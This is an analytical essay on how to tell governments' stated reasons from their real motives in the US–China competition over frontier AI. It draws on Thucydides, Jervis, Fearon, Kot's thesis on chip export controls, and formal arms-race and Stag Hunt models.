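# Stated reasons and underlying motives in the competition between states over AI

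## Stated reasons, motives and the contest over frontier AI

Governments that want their countries to lead in artificial intelligence cite national security, prosperity, the values the technology will carry, and the need to get there before a rival. Scholars of international politics have long asked whether such stated reasons are also governments' actual motives, and they usually trace the question to a passage in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, which began in 431 BC.

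Athens and Sparta, the two leading powers of Greece, agreed to a thirty years' truce but broke it after fourteen. In *History of the Peloponnesian War* (book 1, chapter 23, in Charles Foster Smith's translation of 1919), Thucydides separates the "reasons publicly alleged" by each side from the "truest explanation". The alleged reasons were quarrels over smaller cities. Athens had helped Corcyra against Sparta's ally Corinth, besieged Potidaea, and shut the merchants of Megara out of the ports of its alliance. The truest explanation, he believes, was that the growth of Athenian power frightened the Spartans and forced them to war. He repeats this judgement later in his account of the Spartan assembly, which had to decide the legal question of whether Athens had broken the treaty. The Spartans voted that it had, he writes, less because their allies' arguments had persuaded them than because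 they feared Athenian power.

Translators differ on how hidden this fear was. Smith calls it the explanation "least often advanced", which could mean that everybody knew the motive but few mentioned it. Richard Crawley's version, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), calls it the one "formally most kept out of sight", which sounds more like concealment. In both versions, Thucydides presents the fear as his own judgment and cites no document for it. He sets out the public complaints first and at length, so that nobody need ask again how the war came about, and he does not call them lies.

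That restraint is worth keeping because the distinction is hard to apply. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported in September 2026 that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said rushing AI safeguards into law would mean that the United States "will lose the race to China". Politicians with different motives and beliefs could say the same thing. One may mean it and be ready to accept the safeguards if China had no AI industry. Another may mean it but also think regulation is bad for business, in which case the reason is real but partial. A third may oppose the safeguards on other grounds and cite China because that argument works, which makes it a pretext. A fourth may sincerely fear a Chinese lead that does not exist.

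Analysts tend to explain American talk of an AI race with China in different ways. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, who was a cyber diplomat under President Obama, called the race in the American case "a rationalization of policy" added after the fact, though he thought it was more deeply built into Chinese politics. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, sees more error than calculation, and in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington whose anxiety about losing leads them to believe selective evidence of Chinese strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that some speakers probably believe the story they tell about China, while others may be inflating it on purpose. None of these analysts claims to have measured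 how common each motive is.

A further difficulty is that officials in the same government may have different motives, so a policy may not have a single national motive behind it. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, was too slow to restrict certain chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump, meanwhile, had put off tougher limits and said that one does not want "to insult China just before you get there". Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Beijing no longer quite knew whom it could talk to in Washington.

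### What makes a reason a motive

A *stated justification* is the reason a government gives, in public or in an official text, for a policy. Bessent gave one when he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A *motive* is the consideration without which the government would not have adopted the policy, whether or not anybody states it. Sparta's fear was a motive if Thucydides is right that Sparta would have let the quarrels over Corcyra and Megara pass had it not been afraid.

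The test under this definition is whether the government would still have adopted the policy if the consideration were absent and everything else were the same. Ryan Hass, the host of the Brookings podcast, remarked that the Trump administration often uses the race with China to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. If the administration would have pursued the same policies even if China had no AI industry, whether for growth or out of a general dislike of regulation, China is a justification for them but not a motive. If it would have dropped them, China is a motive, even if officials also had other considerations in mind.

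The test is whether the policy would have existed without the stated reason, not whether the speaker is honest. An official can sincerely believe in a justification that had no influence on the decision, and a fear based on a false report still passes if the policy depended on it.

The test also works poorly when either of two considerations would be enough alone. A government might be willing to restrict chip exports for military reasons, and equally willing to restrict them to protect its own industry. It would keep the policy if either reason vanished, so neither counts as a motive when tested separately. Removing both together shows that the pair moved the government, but not how much each contributed. The result can also change with the exact question. American officials had worried about Chinese access to advanced chips for years before November 2026, so the worry may well explain why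 there are chip controls at all. But the new rule came shortly after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and without the scandal the same worry might have produced the rule a year later, or a weaker one. In that case, the policy would be motivated by fear, but officials would have adopted it when they did because of embarrassment over the scandal.

Researchers cannot rerun history with one consideration removed, so they have to look for substitutes: a period before the fear arose, a similar country that did not share it, private papers in which officials weigh the options, or an act that makes sense under one motive but not another.

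### Fear, arms races and the vocabulary of AI

The fear Thucydides attributes to the Spartans is close to what theorists now call *structural fear*, which comes from a state's position among armed rivals with no authority above them, and not from any particular act or leader. A change of leaders in Athens would not have removed Sparta's fear, because Athens would still have had its ships and tribute.

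Structural fear can reinforce itself through a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe, so both may arm though neither wants to attack. A state that fortifies its border to keep an army out also gives its own army a safer place to attack from, and the neighbour has to plan for that. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out conditions that make the dilemma more or less severe. Alex Capri, a lecturer in Singapore quoted by CBS News, sees the same pattern in AI. In his view, both countries would be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other.

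An *arms race* is a build-up by two or more rivals, each responding to the other, that is faster than ordinary modernisation. The British and German battleship programmes before 1914 are the textbook example. American officials already use the phrase for AI, and the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". But two countries that both put AI into their factories to raise productivity are modernising rather than racing, because each would do so without a rival. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the United States had repeatedly loosened its own chip restrictions. The November rule, which came after they wrote, weakens the last point somewhat, though China could still buy Nvidia's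 H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. At the end of November 2026, the leading public model on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, was Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic. A model that led a year earlier no longer counts as frontier AI. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual tasks. An employer could use a single such system in place of a competent accountant, programmer or lawyer. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds skilled people, for instance a system that finished in a month the research that would occupy a large institute for decades. These categories have no sharp boundaries. Rendall and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the most competent humans, while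 Edelman thinks one could argue that a form of AGI already exists, and expects no clear moment when everyone will agree that it has arrived.

The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, and the White House said Xi Jinping had agreed to the term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. An American official who promises to lead the world in "superintelligence" may therefore mean chatbots and data centres. The word alone is not evidence that the official expects machines far more intelligent than people, or is racing to build them.

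The distinction matters because the strongest fears are about superintelligence in the narrow sense and the *decisive strategic advantage* it might bring, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. An ordinary lead falls well short of that. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. An AI that could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, removing its nuclear deterrent, would come much closer to giving a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about this. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

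### The contest in late 2026

In the United States, private companies do most AI development with private capital; the leaders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China relies more on state planning and has more contenders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The American companies are ahead, though in September the policy scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, or thirteen to fourteen if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American work. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial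 Analysis index and the best American one 65, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that the lag might grow to nine months. Chips are the main reason. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* credits the United States with roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of China's computing supply came from remote access to computers abroad, which the November rule is meant to stop.

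The two governments talk while they compete. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Neither government wants to slow down. Trump told the same summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing regards proposals for a slower pace as an American attempt to lock in dominance.

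Most of the evidence about motives concerns these two countries, but others give their own reasons. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. European governments speak of "sovereignty", by which they partly mean not depending on American suppliers who could cut them off.

### What a rival can do and what it means to do

A rival's capabilities (what it could do) and its intentions (what it would do with them) may be hidden. Capabilities include how many chips it has, how good its unreleased models are and how close it is to the next advance. Satellites, spies or inspectors can in principle establish these, but intentions are in people's heads and can change with a new leader or crisis even when capabilities stay the same.

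Uncertainty about capabilities makes intentions matter more. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, and *q* the chance that it would use one to dominate. The danger is *p* × *q*. If a government can establish that *p* is no more than 1 per cent, even a rival that is certain to be hostile poses a danger of at most 1 per cent, and the government has time to watch it. If *p* might be as high as 30 per cent, the danger could be anywhere from zero to 30 per cent, depending largely on *q*, for which the evidence is weakest. A cautious official will then assume the worst about *q*, because the harm from underestimating it could not be undone. Secrecy makes this worse. A laboratory may hold back a model for commercial or safety reasons, but an observer who already distrusts the rival will suspect that it is hiding something.

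*p* is unusually hard to estimate for AI. As Rendall and colleagues observe, AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and the tests that measure it are imprecise. The published figures for China's lag mostly compare models available outside the laboratories. They also describe only the present. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, a process they call an intelligence explosion. If that happened, a six-month lag today would be a poor guide to the countries' relative positions in two years.

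Qian's account suggests that this kind of doubt is present in Washington. She writes that benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people there still ask whether China might have a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She is one analyst reporting conversations from one visit, and she is arguing a case, so her account shows that the attitude exists but not how many officials hold it. She also describes the opposite inference, from intentions to capabilities, in which readers of Chinese policy documents mistake a stated ambition for something China can already do.

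Talks could in theory reduce both kinds of uncertainty. Bessent said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects it to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither government would learn from these measures how far a secret project in the other country had got.

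Fearing a hidden breakthrough, however, requires some belief that one is possible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and Kyle Chan, Edelman's fellow guest on the podcast, says China's leaders are convinced that AI is important but are not much occupied with AGI. An official who thinks this way may talk of a race and fear a rival's better drones, cyberattacks or factories, but has no reason to fear its secret lead in superintelligence.

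## What fear, ambition and domestic interest would each lead a state to do

Almost any motive could lead a government to subsidise chip factories, approve data centres and talk of a race. Governments with different motives would act differently if the rival fell behind or offered a treaty, or if the companies that profit from the policy lost their political allies. Their responses could help distinguish five possible motives: fear of a rival, the wish for dominance, economic growth, the survival of the regime, and gains to domestic groups.

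### Five motives and what each predicts

Theorists call a state that competes out of fear a *security seeker*. It wants to keep what it has and would stop competing if it could be sure of its safety. It should therefore compete harder when it learns that its rival is gaining and ease off when the rival falls back. It should also be interested in limits that bind both sides, provided it can verify that the rival is complying.

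A *greedy state*, in the technical sense, wants more than safety and would compete even if it felt secure. It can be expected to keep competing after its rival has fallen behind, reject equal limits, and use its lead to extract concessions. Some scholars read the AI competition this way. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), cites Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, who argue that a rising power has to innovate if it wants primacy, and that the dominant power will probably try to cut off the rising power's supply of technology.

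Fear and ambition are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that, with no authority above states, the surest way to be safe is to have as much power as possible. If they are right, a fearful state will keep pressing on after its rival drops back, just as an ambitious one would, and the main predicted difference between the two motives disappears. Defensive realists reply that a state that grabs for power drives others to arm or ally against it, so a sensible state seeking security will limit how much power it pursues.

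Governments can also define security so broadly that it includes dominance. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a French spokesman of 1930 for whom security covered the world's respect, the nation's economic interests and its "grandeur". An American official who thinks the United States is safe only while it leads in AI would fit both the fearful and the ambitious type. If he would not settle for verified parity, his motive works like ambition, even if he sincerely calls it security.

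A government that wants economic growth would invest where the return is highest, whether or not it had a rival. It would care more about *diffusion*, the spread of AI through the economy and its export abroad, than about having the single most capable model, and it would be reluctant to turn away customers. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that diffusion also adds more to national power in the long run than having the most advanced technology at home, so a patient government with military aims might also prioritize diffusion. The growth motive isn't necessarily peaceful, either. Kot points to the tariffs Western governments have put on Chinese electric cars, which have little direct military use, and suggests that the United States and China might race for AI even if they had no military quarrel. The best evidence of an economic motive is a government competing as hard over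 products that lack military value as over products that have it.

The motive of regime survival should show mainly in domestic policy. A ruling party worried about its hold on power would restrict what domestic models may say and delay its own companies' products, even if this helped a foreign competitor. None of the other motives gives it a reason to accept that outcome. Jinghan Zeng has written about China's AI policy in terms of regime security. An elected government that slows automation to avoid job losses before a vote has a weaker version of the same motive.

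If gains to domestic groups drive policy, we would expect it to change when the governing coalition changes, even if the rival has done nothing new. We would also expect rules to exempt favoured companies that would otherwise lose money. Jack Snyder explains how groups with narrow interests can form a coalition whose policy is more aggressive than any of them wanted. But alarm about China benefits defence contractors and hurts chipmakers with Chinese customers, so domestic interests can also work against competition. Kot regards the evidence that technology companies drive the AI competition as anecdotal so far. Kot also cites a caution from the political scientist Charles Glaser: an arms build-up may be a response to a dangerous world, so before blaming lobbyists one has to know what the government would have done without them.

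Two different motives can produce the same visible behaviour, a problem called *observational equivalence*. The licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China look like a policy for growth or for Nvidia's shareholders, but a government that fears China could also have allowed them. In the 1990s, a group of American officials known as the "Run Faster" coalition argued that if American companies refused to sell, foreign ones would do so instead, and that the American military would suffer because it depended on the American companies' health. More examples of the same behaviour don't help to identify the motive, so the analyst has to find a situation in which the motives would lead to different choices.

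### Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis's article explains why observers can sometimes tell fear from ambition and sometimes cannot. It begins with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go for the rabbit, and the others know this. States that would all prefer mutual restraint may likewise end up arming. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so players have an offensive reason to defect as well as a defensive one. An observer who sees only that both players defected cannot tell which game they were playing.

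Jervis found this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither builds, which would have saved both countries the money.

How strongly fear drives a state depends on what it would lose by holding back while its rival went ahead. Opponents of a crash programme for the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Both groups could have had the same motive, because they disagreed about how much a lead mattered.

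Jervis then asks when a state can make itself safer only by making another less safe. The first of the two parts of his answer is the *offence-defence balance*, or whether it is easier to take territory and destroy the enemy's army than to defend one's own. He considers separately how much a state must spend to offset a rival's attacking forces and how much it gains by striking first.

The cost of offsetting a rival's new forces matters most for arms races. If, for example, each country could offset $100 of the other's new forces by spending $50, a $100 million increase by one would lead the other to add $50 million, then the first to add $25 million, and the increases would shrink toward zero. If offsetting $100 took $150, the responses would be $150 million, then $225 million, and so on. Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier put this kind of reaction into equations. The advantage of striking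 first matters more in a crisis, when even a state that wants peace may attack because waiting is too dangerous.

The second part is whether offensive arms can be told apart from defensive ones. Fortifications keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade. Most delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Many other weapons are harder to classify. Egypt, for example, needed anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive, to attack Israel in 1973.

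Combining the two gives four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | "Doubly dangerous". Security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and may have to strike first. | A security dilemma exists but is milder. States can be reasonably safe together, though their arms do not reveal their motives. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Security seekers can arm differently from aggressors, and others get some warning. | "Doubly stable". Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

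In the bottom row's worlds, a state's choice of weapons is evidence about its motive. In the top row's, the only evidence is how many it buys, and Jervis warns that a heavily armed state may be merely insecure. An insecure state will disarm if others conciliate it and arm further if they confront it.

In 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what more arms could be for. He was right to be suspicious, but inferring a rival's aims from the size of its forces often fails, because governments underestimate how threatening they look and therefore how much defence the rival may think it needs.

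### Where AI belongs

AI belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures cannot be told apart. The same chips and often the same models serve hospitals, banks and armies, and a system that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses are so closely integrated that inspectors could not check one without seeing the secrets of the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on markings, separate hardware or safety protocols to make military systems recognisable, which would move AI into the bottom row, where the two postures can be distinguished.

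It is less clear which column AI belongs in. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, leave open whether emerging technologies will favour attack or defence. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, offers a partial answer for the two nuclear powers most involved. He thinks that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike, that nobody could test such a strike realistically, and that AGI will not provide a perfect defence against missiles. Jervis had already argued that nuclear deterrence has much the same effect as an advantage for defence. If both are right, AI sits in the milder world of the top row, at least as far as national survival is concerned. Attackers could still have the advantage in cyberattacks and other harm below the nuclear threshold.

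But governments act on what they believe, and they may believe their situation is more dangerous than it is. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack had the advantage. They armed and mobilised accordingly, then found that trenches and machine guns had made defence far stronger. Jervis thinks they could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood their own weapons. Karl Mueller makes a similar point about AGI. A disarming strike may be technically impossible, but a government that fears a rival will soon be able to launch one might attack to prevent it. A security seeker that believed AI could give a decisive strategic advantage would therefore behave as if it lived in the doubly dangerous world, where its conduct is hardest to distinguish from a greedy state's.

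### Kot's thesis on chip controls

Kot uses the concept of *dual-use distinguishability* to explain why American officials came to see Chinese civilian technology as a military threat. The term refers to how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Earlier writers mostly treated this as a property of the technology, but Kot adds two properties of the country that has it. The first is how much control the state has over private companies, which it could order to pass technology to the army. The second is civil-military integration, the extent to which the civilian and military sectors share factories, research and staff. When either is high, foreign governments find it harder to trust civilian buyers, and Kot expects them to tighten export controls.

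The thesis tests this on a single case, American controls on exports to China since 1949. Under Mao, the state ran the economy, and the United States embargoed almost everything until 1971. After the Chinese army attacked protesters in 1989, Washington banned arms sales but let civilian trade grow, reasoning that it could tell civilian buyers from military ones. From 1996, a Chinese civilian buyer could import an American computer of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million. China was privatising small state companies at the time, which made the distinction more believable. As late as 2020, about 98 per cent of controlled dual-use exports to China, by value, needed no licence.

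Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese government promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for using civilian technology in defence, and strengthened the Communist Party's hold on companies. The United States responded by adding Chinese organisations to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not freely sell. Kot, who used a language model to sort the official reasons for listing, found that Chinese entries justified by military use in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025, about two-thirds of the additions. In October 2022, the department restricted exports of advanced chips to China as a whole. Kot reads this as a sign that officials had given up trying to separate good buyers from bad.

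Kot lists several limits. One case cannot show that the theory holds for other pairs of rivals, and the thesis leaves out how China sees the United States, where the military and private industry also have deep links. A more serious problem is that hostility could explain both halves of the finding. A government that already sees China as an enemy will restrict exports and also stop believing that any Chinese company is civilian. Testing this would require two periods of equal hostility, with China's companies more clearly civilian in one than in the other. Kot doubts that such periods exist.

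The chronology suggests that hostility comes first. In the 1980s, the Chinese state was deeply involved in the economy, but the United States sold China torpedoes, radar and equipment for making artillery shells because it wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Kot accepts that distinguishability was irrelevant then. Distinguishability may therefore explain why Washington moved from lists of companies to rules for a whole country once the two countries were at odds, better than it explains why there were controls at all.

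Kot's thesis is also hard to treat as evidence of motive, because it uses the strictness of American export controls to measure how threatened officials felt. A government that wanted to preserve its dominance or protect its own chip industry could have issued the same controls, so their strictness cannot show that fear was behind them. The official reasons in the Entity List do not settle this, since they are stated justifications. For example, when the Commerce Department listed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2019, the official reason was mainly that it had violated sanctions on Iran. According to Kot, other calculations also played a part, including pressure on China in trade negotiations.

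### Why statements reveal little and some acts reveal more

James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains why it seldom works for governments to simply tell each other what they want. War harms both sides, so two states should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. For example, a leader who is willing to concede a disputed island has reason to call it vital.

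A state that seeks security wants its rival to believe that it is only defending itself. A greedy state wants the same, to keep its rival calm while it gains ground. Since both will claim to be acting in defense, an observer learns almost nothing about a state's motives from the claim. Even sincerity would not fully solve the problem because, as Fearon and Jervis both point out, a government cannot bind its successors.

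Acts can reveal more than words about a state's motives if they are *costly signals*, meaning that they would set back a state with one motive much more than a state with another. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who has worked on trust between states, uses the end of the Cold War as an example. Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles and let American inspectors onto Soviet sites, and in 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men. A leadership that planned to intimidate Western Europe would have been giving up the means to do it, while one that mainly wanted safety would have given up much less. Such a gesture has to be too large for a greedy state to imitate but small enough for a frightened state to risk.

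High spending alone does not make a signal costly in this sense, because a $100 billion data centre is expensive for both a security seeker and a greedy state, and both may want it.

### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative figures, which do not estimate any real government's behaviour, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an observer gives even odds to fear and ambition as a rival's motive, and then sees a large build-up of computing power. She thinks a fearful state would build with a probability of 90 per cent and an ambitious one with 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fear is now

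0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The build-up may have alarmed everybody, but it has moved her estimate by about one percentage point.

Now suppose that the rival instead accepts intrusive inspection of its data centres, which she thinks a fearful state would do with a probability of 50 per cent and an ambitious one with 10 per cent. Starting again from even odds, the probability of fear becomes

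0.5 × 0.50 / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.83.

The important number is the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is five to one for the inspection and almost one to one for the build-up.

By the same figures, a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. A fearful state would refuse inspection half the time and an ambitious one nine times in ten, so a refusal lowers the probability of fear only from 50 to about 36 per cent. The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. An observer who initially gave fear a 10 per cent chance would raise it only to about 36 per cent after the rival accepted inspection, so two honest analysts could see the same concession and still disagree.

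For AI, the 50 per cent may be too high. If Vaynman and Volpe are right that inspection would expose military and commercial secrets, many frightened states would refuse as well. If only 20 per cent of them accepted, an acceptance would raise the probability of fear to 67 per cent instead of 83. States also have motives other than fear and ambition. A regime worried about its survival might refuse because it did not want foreigners inside the systems it uses to watch its citizens. An observer who considered only those two motives would mistake its refusal for evidence of ambition.

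### Can great powers read each other's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so competition will remain the norm. His International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, applies this argument to the two countries. Since neither can be confident that the other is peaceful, both feel compelled to strengthen their forces and alliances, and each alarms the other by doing so. In a later book, Rosato examines relationships that historians often describe as trusting, including those between Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and between the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds mistrust and a struggle for advantage in all of them. His finding about the end of the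 Cold War challenges Kydd, who treats that case as the model of successful reassurance.

This argument does not require a greedy state, because two states that seek only security would also compete if they could not tell what the other intended. It is therefore compatible with *Assumption #1* (Ashford 2021), which argues that there is remarkably little evidence that aggressive states cause great-power competition, and that China's intentions remain an open question.

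Glaser and Kydd were among four scholars who answered Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), in the journal International Security. Both had already made the opposing case in books. Kydd argues that a signal is useful if it changes the odds, even if some doubt remains. Glaser adds that uncertainty about a rival's motives does not by itself make competition the best policy. Where defence is strong, a state can risk some restraint, and a state that competes anyway may convince its rival that it is greedy.

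Much of the dispute is about how confident a government has to be before it acts on its estimate, which depends on the stakes. Suppose restraint brings a gain *G* if the rival is a security seeker and a loss *L* if it is greedy. Restraint is worthwhile when the probability that the rival is a security seeker exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss is twice the gain, the government needs about 67 per cent, and the 83 per cent from the inspection example is well above that. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, it needs about 99 per cent, and every signal in the example leaves the probability far below that.

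A government deciding whether to share methods for testing AI models is probably nearer the first case. It would lose something if the rival cheated, but it could stop sharing. A government that is asked to pause work on superintelligence, and is convinced that whoever gets there first will dominate the rest, is in the second case. Rosato's pessimism holds in that case even if Kydd is right that signals carry information. It would be less justified if the government could detect cheating early enough to catch up, because this would reduce *L*. Inspection could therefore help even if the government learned nothing about the rival's motives from its willingness to be inspected.

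## What models of arms races show when progress is hidden

A government that cannot see how far its rival has progressed must decide how much to arm based on an estimate. Formal models are useful because the modeller can change the states' motives while keeping their information fixed, or the reverse. They show how a government with a given motive would behave, but not which motive a real government has.

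### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described an arms race with one equation for each state. If *x* is a state's level of arms and *y* is its rival's, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

and the rival has a mirror-image equation with its own constants. The left-hand side is the rate at which the state builds up. The reaction term, *k*, is how strongly it responds to each unit of arms the rival has. The cost term, *a*, is the drag that existing arms put on further building, since somebody has to pay for them. The constant *g* stands for whatever would make the state arm even if the rival had nothing, such as ambition or an old grievance.

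Two identical rivals with *a* = 1 stop building when d*x*/d*t* reaches zero, at a level of *g* / (1 − *k*) each. Two "reactive" states with *k* = 0.6 and *g* = 2 settle at 5, and so do two "self-driven" states with *k* = 0.2 and *g* = 4. Three of a reactive state's five units are a response to its rival, compared with one of a self-driven state's five, but an observer who counts weapons (or chips) sees the same race.

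An observer can tell the two states apart only when the rival's level changes. If a treaty holds the rival at 4, the reactive state falls to 0.6 × 4 + 2 = 4.4 and the self-driven state to 0.2 × 4 + 4 = 4.8. If the rival disarmed completely, they would fall to 2 and 4. A collapse by the rival is therefore much more informative than a small setback, from which an observer whose estimates are off by half a unit could learn nothing.

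However, a large *k* does not prove that a state is acting out of fear. A state that wants to dominate also watches its rival, because a lead is relative. A state that insists on having 1.5 times as much as its rival has a *k* of 1.5, and if both states insisted on that, under the model's equations they would build without limit. The model separates building that depends on the rival from building that does not, which is not the same as separating fear from ambition.

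A state can respond only to what it believes its rival has, so hidden progress affects the model through *y*. If one of the reactive states believes its rival is at 8 when the rival is really at 5, it builds to 0.6 × 8 + 2 = 6.8. The rival then responds to the real 6.8. If the first state keeps overestimating by 3, it settles at about 7.8 and the rival at about 6.7, both above the original 5, though neither has changed its aims. American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s rested on an overestimate of this kind.

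The error also makes the motive harder to identify. Overestimating the rival by 3 adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the state's equation, the same as raising *g* from 2 to 3.8. An outsider who knows the rival's true level, but not what the government believed, will see a state that builds more than the threat requires and may well attribute this to ambition. More data on arms levels would not correct this mistake, because he would need to know what the government's intelligence reports contained.

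### The same race with different preferences

States in Richardson's model react by a fixed rule, but in game theory they choose, so the modeler has to specify what they want. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on racing to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

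If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each state now does better by racing whatever the other does. In either game, a government that expects its rival to race will race too. But if the rival verifiably stops, a government with the first set of preferences also stops, while one with the second takes the lead.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the usual argument for racing as the claim that if we don't build AI, they will, where "they" may be another company or China. Someone who makes this argument might welcome a verified halt or might exploit one.

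A government that would welcome a halt may still race if it isn't confident enough that its rival will hold back, and the confidence it needs again depends on the stakes. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, restraint is better once the chance that the rival holds back exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent. If the payoffs were 9 for racing alone and 6 for a mutual race, the game would still be a Stag Hunt, since both sides would prefer the 10 from mutual restraint, but restraint would require 86 per cent confidence. A government could then sincerely prefer mutual restraint, think its rival would probably hold back, and race anyway.

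### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which seeing each other's progress can make rivals less safe. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a capability at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

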